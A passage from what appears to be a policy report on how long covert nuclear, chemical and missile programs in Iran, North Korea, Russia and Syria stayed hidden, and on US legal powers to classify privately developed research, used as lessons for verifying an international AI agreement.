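Iran also worked on the weapon itself. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes activities that began in the late 1980s and were part of a project called the AMAD Plan by the early 2000s. The assessment concluded that Iran had an organization suitable for coordinating weapons research before the end of 2003. Information from other governments indicated that Iran then halted the plan and cleaned or disposed of its equipment. Some work continued without central coordination, including computer modeling of a nuclear explosive between 2005 and 2009. The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* reprints the IAEA's conclusion that Iran had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some of the relevant skills.

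Iran denied that the AMAD Plan had existed, and much of the evidence had more than one explanation. For example, Iran had developed fast, precisely timed detonators, which a nuclear weapon needs but which the oil industry and conventional forces also use. Iran said it had wanted safer detonators after a series of accidents. The IAEA found that the first five accidents on Iran's list did not fit the dates of the detonator work.

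Counting nuclear material did not help much either. In 2011, inspectors found a possible gap of several kilograms of natural uranium in one laboratory's records, but after further analysis they decided it was within normal measurement error. The IAEA also concluded that any nuclear material available to Iran's AMAD Plan would have been too little for the agency's accounting to detect.

Most of what outsiders knew came from documents and satellite images that governments supplied to the IAEA. The agency published its detailed account in November 2011, more than twenty years after the earliest activities. Iran had stopped the coordinated work about eight years before publication, so this exposure could not have ended the main project.

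The delay also gave Iran time to remove evidence. Satellite images indicated that Iran had installed a large steel cylinder at the Parchin military complex in 2000, apparently for testing high explosives, and had then put up a building around it. The IAEA asked to visit in February 2012. Over the following months, satellite images showed crews covering the building, replacing parts of it, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping away soil. When the agency's director general entered the building in September 2015, the cylinder was gone. Samples contradicted Iran's claim that it had stored chemicals for explosives there. They also contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material in the building.

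In 2019 and 2020, the IAEA used its rights under the Additional Protocol to take samples at three undeclared locations in Iran (Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan) and found man-made uranium particles at each. It had these rights because Iran had resumed applying the protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA (2025) also concluded that Iranian workers had drilled and processed a disc of uranium metal at a fourth location, Lavisan-Shian. Iran had cleaned and leveled that site in 2003 and 2004, so a later visit could not have verified anything.

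The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that the sites at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program until the early 2000s. The IAEA also found that some of the activities used undeclared nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Iran blamed sabotage for the uranium particles found at the sites. Even with the stronger rules, inspectors needed more than 15 years to establish what Iran had done there.

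### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026.

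Before the first strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, and it had verified all but 8 kilograms of that. At 60 percent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency can no longer say how much of it remains or where it is. In February 2026, satellite images showed vehicles regularly using the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

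Iran declared another enrichment plant on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to any other Iranian facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council that month. Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

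None of this proves that Iran is secretly building a bomb. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reported. But satellites are much better at spotting construction than at tracking a few hundred kilograms of uranium. Inspectors had been unable to monitor centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's known enrichment capacity and ended most of the remaining monitoring.

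### North Korea's plutonium and centrifuges

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. The IAEA tested this claim with samples from the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon.

The test relied on the radioactive decay of plutonium-241, which turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the accumulated americium. If *R* is the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 and *t* is the number of years since separation, then *R* ≈ 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1. The ratio is about 0.05 after one year and 0.16 after three. The Yongbyon samples indicated at least three separations between 1989 and 1991, but not how much plutonium North Korea had obtained.

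American satellite images also revealed two apparent waste sites that North Korea had not declared. The IAEA asked for a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced its withdrawal from the NPT, then suspended the withdrawal in June. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, so exposure did interrupt this program, but only through a negotiated deal.

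While the freeze was in force, North Korea obtained centrifuge technology from Khan's network. American analysts noticed its purchases of related materials, and in October 2002 US officials accused it of running a secret enrichment program. They said North Korean diplomats had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The exposure of the enrichment program led to the collapse of the deal that restrained the plutonium program. The United States stopped the fuel oil deliveries. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and resumed making plutonium. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

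Outsiders argued for years about how advanced North Korea's enrichment work was. In November 2010, North Korean officials mentioned an enrichment plant to Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. Pritchard advised them to show it to inspectors, or at least to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Hecker's *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) describes the modern plant he saw there on November 12.

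Hecker had long believed that North Korea was enriching uranium, but he wrote for the American Physical Society that he was stunned to see 2,000 centrifuges and an ultramodern control room. In his slides for *Return trip to North Korea* (2010), he quoted an official who told him that "no one believed us" when North Korea announced its enrichment plans in 2009. Foreign monitors had worked at Yongbyon until April 2009, so North Korea must have installed the plant within the next 19 months. That speed suggests that its engineers had practiced at another, undiscovered site.

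Showing the plant did not stop its expansion. Grossi said in November 2026 that North Korea was enlarging its enrichment facility at Yongbyon and had finished the exterior of the extension in late October, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

### How long each program stayed hidden

The starting dates are approximate, and some programs have two useful dates of exposure.

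| Program | Start | Exposure | Lag | What exposed it | Did exposure stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, enrichment | 1981 | 1991 | 10 years | Defector, satellites and postwar inspections | Yes, after military defeat |
| Iran, centrifuges and Natanz | 1985; Natanz around 2000 | 2002 | 17 years; about 2 for Natanz | Dissidents, then inspections and sampling | Paused, then resumed |
| Iran, weapons research | Late 1980s | 2011 | More than 20 years | Documents and satellite images from other governments | Main project had ended in 2003 |
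| Iran, Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | 2 to 3 years | Western intelligence | No |
| North Korea, plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | 3 years | Inspections, sampling and satellites | Frozen from 1994 to 2002 |
| North Korea, enrichment | Late 1990s | 2002; plant shown in 2010 | About 5 years; about 12 for the plant | Procurement, then North Korea itself | No |

In Iran, large buildings were discovered soonest. Intelligence agencies found Fordow within about three years, even though it was inside a mountain, while centrifuge research in workshops and laboratories went undeclared for 17 years. But this is not a reliable rule, because North Korean engineers installed centrifuges at a site that satellites were already watching, in a plant the country did not reveal until 2010.

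### Pressure and earlier intentions

North Korea is the clearest case of a country that intended to pursue a plutonium program before it joined the NPT. It had already begun building the Yongbyon reactor, and it joined largely because the Soviet Union wanted it to. Iran's weapons research also seems to have grown out of security fears, since it began in the late 1980s, after years of war with Iraq and long before the sanctions over its nuclear program.

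Pressure pushed some of Iran's work out of sight. Iran told the IAEA that sanctions had made it hard to buy nuclear equipment openly, and the IAEA had information that Iran made purchases through companies with no direct link to its atomic agency or defense ministry. If Iran's explanation is true, threats of attack also led it to build Fordow. But pressure reduced the weapons project. Iran halted the coordinated work in late 2003, after the exposure of Natanz and the American invasion of Iraq, and the work that continued was smaller and scattered.

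Of the three countries' programs, North Korea's uranium enrichment comes closest to being work that an agreement pushed into secrecy. The 1994 deal froze the country's plutonium production under inspection, and North Korea then pursued uranium enrichment at sites inspectors could not visit. It might have wanted a second route to the bomb anyway, and its missile dealings with Pakistan had begun before the freeze. Still, the monitoring of plutonium production made enrichment more valuable to North Korea, because enrichment was not monitored.

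## Hidden chemical and missile work in Russia and Syria

In the chemical and missile cases, other governments often suspected a violation years before they could prove it, and proving it did not always stop the violation. Detection means that at least one outside government has good reason to believe a violation is under way. Proof means that this government can convince others, such as its allies or a treaty body. A response is what governments then do to stop the work or keep the violator from benefiting from it. The exposure lag usually ends between detection and proof, often with a public accusation that the accused state denies.

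### What the Chemical Weapons Convention bans

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997 and has 193 members. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Each member must declare and destroy any stocks and weapons plants it has. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague, checks the destruction and also inspects civilian chemical plants.

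The ban covers every toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that suit that purpose. For example, a waterworks may keep chlorine to treat water, but nobody may put it in a bomb. The convention also lists some chemicals in schedules that determine what members must declare. Schedule 1 contains those with little use except as weapons, but a member may still hold up to a tonne of them in total for medicine, research and work on protection. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for medicine or research does not have to declare them.

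### Soviet work on Novichok agents

In the early 1970s, Soviet chemists began developing a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok ("newcomer"). They worked at a state institute for organic chemistry in Moscow and at its branch in Shikhany, on the Volga. Nerve agents block an enzyme that the body needs to stop nerve signals, and victims can suffocate when their breathing muscles fail.

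Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Moscow institute, ran the department that checked for leaking traces of the secret work that foreign spies might collect. He described the program in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991 and, with the chemist Lev Fedorov, in a second article in September 1992. The authorities arrested him the next month for revealing state secrets, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1994.

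The Soviet work broke no treaty, since the Geneva Protocol banned only the use of chemical weapons. But diplomats were negotiating a wider ban during the 1980s, and Mirzayanov said the program's chemists prepared for it by designing versions of the weapons that soldiers could mix from two ingredients, each of which could pass as an ordinary industrial or farm chemical. If he was right, the program began because of rivalry, and the chemists made it harder to recognize because they expected a treaty.

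Western governments knew more about Novichok than they published. German media reported in 2018 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had obtained a sample from a Russian scientist in the 1990s and that the German government had shared the formula with a few allies. In a leaked 2009 cable, the US State Department told diplomats to avoid discussing Mirzayanov's memoir, which printed several formulas. Officials probably feared helping others make the agents. As a result, no government proposed adding Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules until after the first known attack on a foreign target.

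### The poisonings of 2018 and 2020

Russia ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in November 1997 and declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the world's largest stock. It declared no Novichok agents. It finished destroying the declared stock in September 2017, and the OPCW confirmed this.

Less than six months later, on March 4, 2018, a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Both survived. In June, a local man found a perfume bottle that contained more of the agent and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who died. Britain charged Russian military intelligence officers. It also told its NATO allies that Russia had begun testing ways to deliver nerve agents in the 2000s and had made small quantities of Novichok within the previous decade. Russia denied these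 allegations.

In November 2019, the convention's members added groups of Novichok agents to Schedule 1, effective June 2020. In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. German, French and Swedish laboratories identified a Novichok agent, and the OPCW found that his samples contained a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list.

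The OPCW had verified only what Russia declared, so the destruction of 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons did not show whether Russia was still researching nerve agents. The poison for an assassination fits in a perfume bottle, so a laboratory can make the few grams needed without the bunkers that a wartime stockpile requires. Its staff can say they are testing antidotes or gas masks. The Moscow institute had also stayed open and helped to develop the methods for destroying the old weapons, which gave its chemists a lawful reason to work with nerve agents.

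The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the Salisbury poison and noted its high purity, but did not say who had made it. Russia pointed out that other countries had studied the same agents. Chemical analysis alone could not prove Russian responsibility, so Britain relied on travel records, camera footage and intelligence, some of which it kept secret. This evidence convinced its allies. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats within weeks, but the expulsions did not prevent the later attack on Navalny.

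### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria began building a chemical arsenal decades before it joined the convention. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened to attack, and Syria joined to ward off airstrikes, according to AP (2026). It acceded on September 14, and the treaty took effect for Syria on October 14.

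Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried them away in 2014, and other countries destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But its inspectors soon found that the declaration conflicted with their samples, the documents and what Syrian officials told them. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Syria had resolved only seven of the 26 issues inspectors had raised since 2014. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

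New attacks gave outsiders stronger evidence. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. That October, a joint UN and OPCW team concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Laboratories had matched impurities in the sarin to precursor chemicals from Syria's own stock. The OPCW had been able to sample that stock before its destruction because Syria had declared it.

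Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of that team's mandate in late 2017. The convention's members then created a new OPCW team to identify attackers. In April 2020, it found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Ltamenah in March 2017. Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* that the OPCW's Executive Council inferred from this that if Syria had used such weapons after 2014, its declaration could not have covered its whole program.

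The council gave Syria 90 days to declare the rest, but Syria completed none of the required steps. In April 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization. Syria went on obstructing the inspectors. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that Syria refused a visa to an inspector who had visited many times before, and that it would not explain why it had moved cylinders without permission.

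### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Israel then bombed suspected chemical stocks to keep them from the new rulers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, and may have destroyed evidence along with weapons.

Syria's new government invited OPCW inspectors in. Assad's officials had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons work. Between March 2025 and May 2026, its teams visited over 20 locations, took 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. They found a chemical warfare agent in decaying, buried barrels. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

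In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*. By then the Syrian government had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. It amended its old declaration in June, and the council restored Syria's voting rights on July 9, although 19 issues were still open.

The OPCW's director-general said in November that its teams had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The teams had also found what they believed was equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The search may slow down. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that the OPCW is short of money because members, above all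 the United States, have paid their dues late.

Inspectors had known since 2014 that Syria's account was incomplete, and the council's 2013 decision gave them an unusually broad right to inspect any site that a member state identified as part of the program. They still took more than 12 years to find these weapons, and did so only with the help of a government that wanted them found. A right of access is of limited use to inspectors who do not know where to go, and Assad's officials controlled the roads, the visas and the witnesses.

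Syria is an example of a state that joined a treaty under threat and then cheated. Assad's government declared only part of its arsenal, which let it avoid an American attack while keeping some of its weapons.

### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours.

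The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. Under a procedure called managed access, the state may cover equipment, lock away papers and limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

A state might therefore have about five days to clean up, which is enough time to remove a few grams of nerve agent, although traces might remain. The state could also erase an AI model and its training records in that time, but moving thousands of chips unnoticed would be much harder.

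No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). None appears to have done so since. The inspections of undeclared Syrian sites in 2026 took place with the government's consent, under the mandate to check its declaration.

States have several reasons for this restraint. A request has to name a place and explain the suspicion, which may tell the accused state what foreign intelligence services know and how they learned it. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. It might also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's defensive laboratories. The longer states go without requesting an inspection, the more hostile the first request will seem. The United States accused Iran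 for years of violating the convention but did not request an inspection.

Only member states can start an investigation. OPCW (2025) reminded the council that the organization's staff cannot do so on their own initiative. Many members have also neglected the practical arrangements for inspections. By May 2025, 51 had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 20 had given no usable information about visas.

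Governments have preferred milder measures. Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples in Salisbury, and Germany did the same for Navalny. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain asked Russia for clarification about possible non-compliance under another part of the convention. Such a request produces a written answer but does not give anyone access to a laboratory. Russia replied eight days later, and France sent a further letter in May, which the council's chair passed on in OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

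Some lawyers think governments have given up too easily on the stronger tool of challenge inspections. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its partners should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chlorine attack in Douma. A Syrian refusal would at least have been a clear, public violation. But Syria was already obstructing inspectors who had similar rights, so an inspection might have given it time to hide more.

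### The 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under mutual inspection. Inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and each side then relied on national technical means.

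The treaty did not restrict missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let parties test them from land if they used a fixed launcher built only for testing. According to a November 2018 statement by Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, Russia exploited this rule to develop the 9M729 cruise missile. It first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range. An AI developer might similarly divide a prohibited training run into stages that each stay below the compute threshold.

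American officials say the flight tests began in 2008. They had become concerned by late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. The accusation did not name the missile or describe the tests. Russia said it did not know which missile the Americans meant and asked for details.

The United States had a reason to withhold the flight paths and dates of the tests. Russian engineers could have used them to work out which satellites, radars or informants had supplied the information, and then hidden later tests better. But without those details, allied governments and outside experts had to take the accusation on trust, only a decade after American intelligence had been wrong about Iraqi weapons.

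An American official publicly named the 9M729 in late 2017. Russia then admitted the missile existed but said its range was below the limit. In January 2019, Russia showed journalists and foreign military attachés a launcher and a missile canister and gave a maximum range of 480 kilometers. American officials did not attend, because looking at a canister does not show how far the missile can fly. Russia also accused the United States of violations, in particular installing missile defense launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles.

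NATO's foreign ministers declared in December 2018 that Russia was violating the treaty, after Washington had shared more intelligence with them. The United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on August 2. By then Russia had deployed the missile. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials said Russia had fired 9M729s at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. If they are right, the best public evidence of the missile's range came from its use in war, 17 years after the first test.

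The 9M729 missile is better evidence than Novichok or Syria that a restriction can cause secrecy. Vladimir Putin complained in 2007 that the INF Treaty bound Russia while neighbors such as China built the missiles it banned. Russia could have withdrawn on six months' notice, but that would have freed the United States to deploy similar missiles in Europe. Violating the treaty secretly let Russia build the missile while the United States remained bound.

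### The time between detection, proof and response

The table measures each lag from the start of the prohibited work. The starting date for Novichok is the least certain, because it rests on British intelligence.

| Case | Start | Detection | Public accusation | Proof that convinced many governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok in Russia | 2000s | Unknown | 2018, roughly 10 to 18 years | 2018, within weeks of the accusation |
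| Syria's undeclared weapons | October 2013 | 2014, about 1 year | April 2017, 3.5 years | October 2017, 4 years |
| 9M729 missile | 2008 | 2011 to 2013, 3 to 5 years | July 2014, about 6 years | December 2018, about 10 years |

The lags before public accusation fall within the range for the nuclear programs, from about two years to more than 20. Syria and the 9M729 show that detection can come much sooner than accusation. American officials suspected the missile violation about three years before they announced it, and they took another four to persuade their allies. Proof came faster in Syria and Salisbury because the violators used the weapons, leaving victims and chemical traces that laboratories could test. A state that trained a prohibited AI model and kept it for its own research might leave no comparable evidence.

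Even convincing proof led to weak responses. Syria lost its vote three and a half years after investigators blamed it for Khan Shaykhun, and American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 did not make it surrender its hidden weapons. When the INF Treaty ended, Russia was free to keep the missile it had built.

The AI agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would have a similar weakness, since the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves, much as Russia protected Syria. Either country could still respond to suspected cheating by the other by resuming its own program, without having to prove a violation. That might deter cheating more effectively than sanctions, but a mistaken suspicion could also end the agreement.

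## Classifying research: atomic secrets, cryptography and AI

In the earlier cases, officials hid work that their own governments had organized. Private companies do most American frontier AI research, so the US government would need legal power over other people's discoveries to keep it secret. It has broad power of this kind over information about nuclear weapons, narrower power over patent applications, and very little over other private research.

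### Restricted Data

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, about a year after the first atomic bombs, and created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without government money or documents, would have created Restricted Data and could commit a crime by sharing it. Congress rewrote the act in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry, which required giving private companies access to some of the data.

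The 1946 act also barred American officials from sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. That June, the United States had proposed that an international authority take control of dangerous atomic work in every country, but the talks failed and the secrecy remained. In this case, secrecy took the place of an international agreement rather than resulting from one. It did not preserve the American monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies, and Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American bomb before the act cut them off, followed in 1952.

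### The Progressive case

In early 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources and interviews, and wanted to show that official secrecy mostly kept citizens out of the debate over nuclear weapons. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication.

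American courts almost never grant such an order, known as a prior restraint, because it stops speech before it happens. In 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would harm press freedom, but wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war.

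In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that described much the same design. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ever ruled on whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret without violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The government kept one magazine from publishing a nuclear weapon design for six months, but it could not stop someone else from working out the same design. A law that made AI methods secret would have the same problem, because several companies often pursue similar ideas at once.

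### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a patent application secret. Patent examiners send sensitive applications to defense agencies for review. If the head of an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent (Patent Office notice, Federal Register, 2025). An order lasts one year, but agencies can keep renewing it. An inventor who deliberately violates an order can go to prison for up to two years.

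Secrecy orders can cover an invention that a private person or company developed and owns without government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The mildest orders only restrict exports, while the strictest forbid all disclosure and require secure storage.

At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, up from 5,915 four years earlier, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies imposed 356 new orders in fiscal year 2024 and lifted 40. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web page evidently updated since its stated date, lists 6,543 orders for fiscal year 2025, with 102 new and 30 lifted. The page is a weak source, but its numbers are consistent with the official total for 2024.

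Few of the new orders apply to private inventors. There were no such "John Doe" orders in 2024 and 18 in 2025, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law. The Federation of American Scientists considers them constitutionally suspect because they restrain private speech in advance. When it reviewed the question in 2007, nobody had successfully challenged one in court. In 2015, the Air Force paid two inventors $63,000 to settle a lawsuit over their secret patent application, leaving the constitutional issue undecided.

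An order can apply only to an invention for which someone has sought a patent, so AI companies can avoid the system by keeping a training method as a trade secret.

### The cryptography disputes

In the mid-1970s, university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, which until then had mostly belonged to governments. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, feared that other countries would adopt these methods. In July 1977, an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that some of its conferences and journals might be breaking arms export rules. The researchers took legal advice and still presented their work at a conference that October.

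The next year, the government imposed secrecy orders on a university professor's encryption device and on the Phasorphone, a privately invented voice scrambler. The inventors protested publicly, and officials lifted both orders within months. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1978 that the government could not constitutionally use the export rules to make researchers get a license before publishing.

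NSA Director Bobby Ray Inman then sought a compromise. In 1981, a panel of academics and NSA representatives recommended voluntary review, in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication but could ignore its advice. Many cooperated, and the agency objected to few papers. Its objections did not always prevent publication. In 1989, it asked Xerox to hold back a paper by Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at the company, but someone leaked the paper and an activist posted it online.

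Export controls on encryption software lasted longer. Peter Junger, a law professor, sued because the rules prevented him from teaching foreign students about encryption software. The government lifted most of its restrictions in 2000, shortly before an appeals court ruled in his favor. *Restricting dangerous research* concludes from this history that export controls on algorithms are hard to implement and can easily fail.

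Voluntary review might work better for AI than it did for cryptography, because a few companies do most frontier AI work, and some of them want government contracts and have commercial reasons to keep their methods private. Cryptographers were scattered across universities and had little reason to please the NSA.

### What officials cannot classify

Most American classification rests on an executive order, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under it, an official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had someone else produce it. The information must also concern one of several listed subjects, which include science and technology related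 to national security, and its release must be likely to cause damage. The order forbids classifying basic research with no clear connection to national security.

Another limit is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Ronald Reagan issued in September 1985. Pentagon officials had spent several years trying to keep unclassified American papers from Soviet scientists. The directive ended this approach for federally funded fundamental research, work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, agencies should leave such research unrestricted as far as possible and classify it if national security requires control.

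NSDD-189 protects a university scientist who wants to publish a paper on training methods. Its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work, so an AI company that keeps its methods to itself has to rely on the executive order's limits and the First Amendment. A president could replace NSDD-189 or the executive order without Congress's approval.

### A training method from a private laboratory

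Suppose an American AI company finds a training method that reaches a given capability with a tenth of the usual computation. The company has used no government money, contract or classified data. A model that had required 10²⁶ FLOP would now require 10²⁵, which about 1,200 H100s could perform in 100 days. The government might badly want to keep the method from spreading, because a rival could use it in a smaller data center that is much harder to find.

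| Power | Could it make the method secret? |
|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | No, because a general training method is not nuclear data |
| Executive order on classification | Only if the government acquired the method or gained control of it |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Only if the company applied for a patent |
| Export controls | No, but they could restrict sharing it with foreigners |
| Voluntary agreement | Yes, for as long as the company cooperated |
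| A new law modeled on Restricted Data | Yes, if the courts upheld it |

The government could gain control by buying the method or by hiring the company to develop it further under a classified contract. If the company does not consent, export controls are probably the government's strongest existing tool. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so a rule covering the method could keep it from the company's foreign staff. But export rules generally do not cover information its owner has already published.

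The government can use export controls quickly. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to SecurityLab's *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (2026). *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the shutdown at nineteen days. The order blocked customers' access to finished models but did not classify Anthropic's training methods.

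Even a new law would be hard to enforce. A company can store a model's weights (its parameters) on a few guarded computers, but knowledge of how to train the model is spread among its staff. RAND, a policy research organization, makes this distinction between weights and algorithmic insights. To protect an insight, the government would have to give security clearances to everyone who knew it or remove them from the work. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get American clearances, and those who left would take the idea with them.

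### A treaty that restricts publication

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go further than any of these American laws. In the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article VIII* would restrict research in five areas:

- better or more efficient methods for creating frontier models
- training methods that spread the work across many sites or use consumer hardware
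- forms of AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

A division of the treaty's agency would sort this research into two categories. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and make it available to the division for review. They would have to prevent "banned" research and could not help anyone do it, whether by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing. The division could change the categories as technology changed.

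If an American company discovered a banned method, the government would have to prevent its publication, which would probably require a new law. A treaty cannot override the First Amendment, so a court could strike the law down. The government could argue that the danger justifies an exception, as it did against *The Progressive*, but *Article VIII* covers much more than weapon designs. Its first area might include a technique that makes an ordinary chatbot cheaper to run. The division could put such a technique in the controlled class, which would reduce the burden on publishing but require officials to make many fine distinctions.

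A government that kept methods secret in order to obey *Article VIII* would create classified work, not covert work.

### Secrecy and inspection

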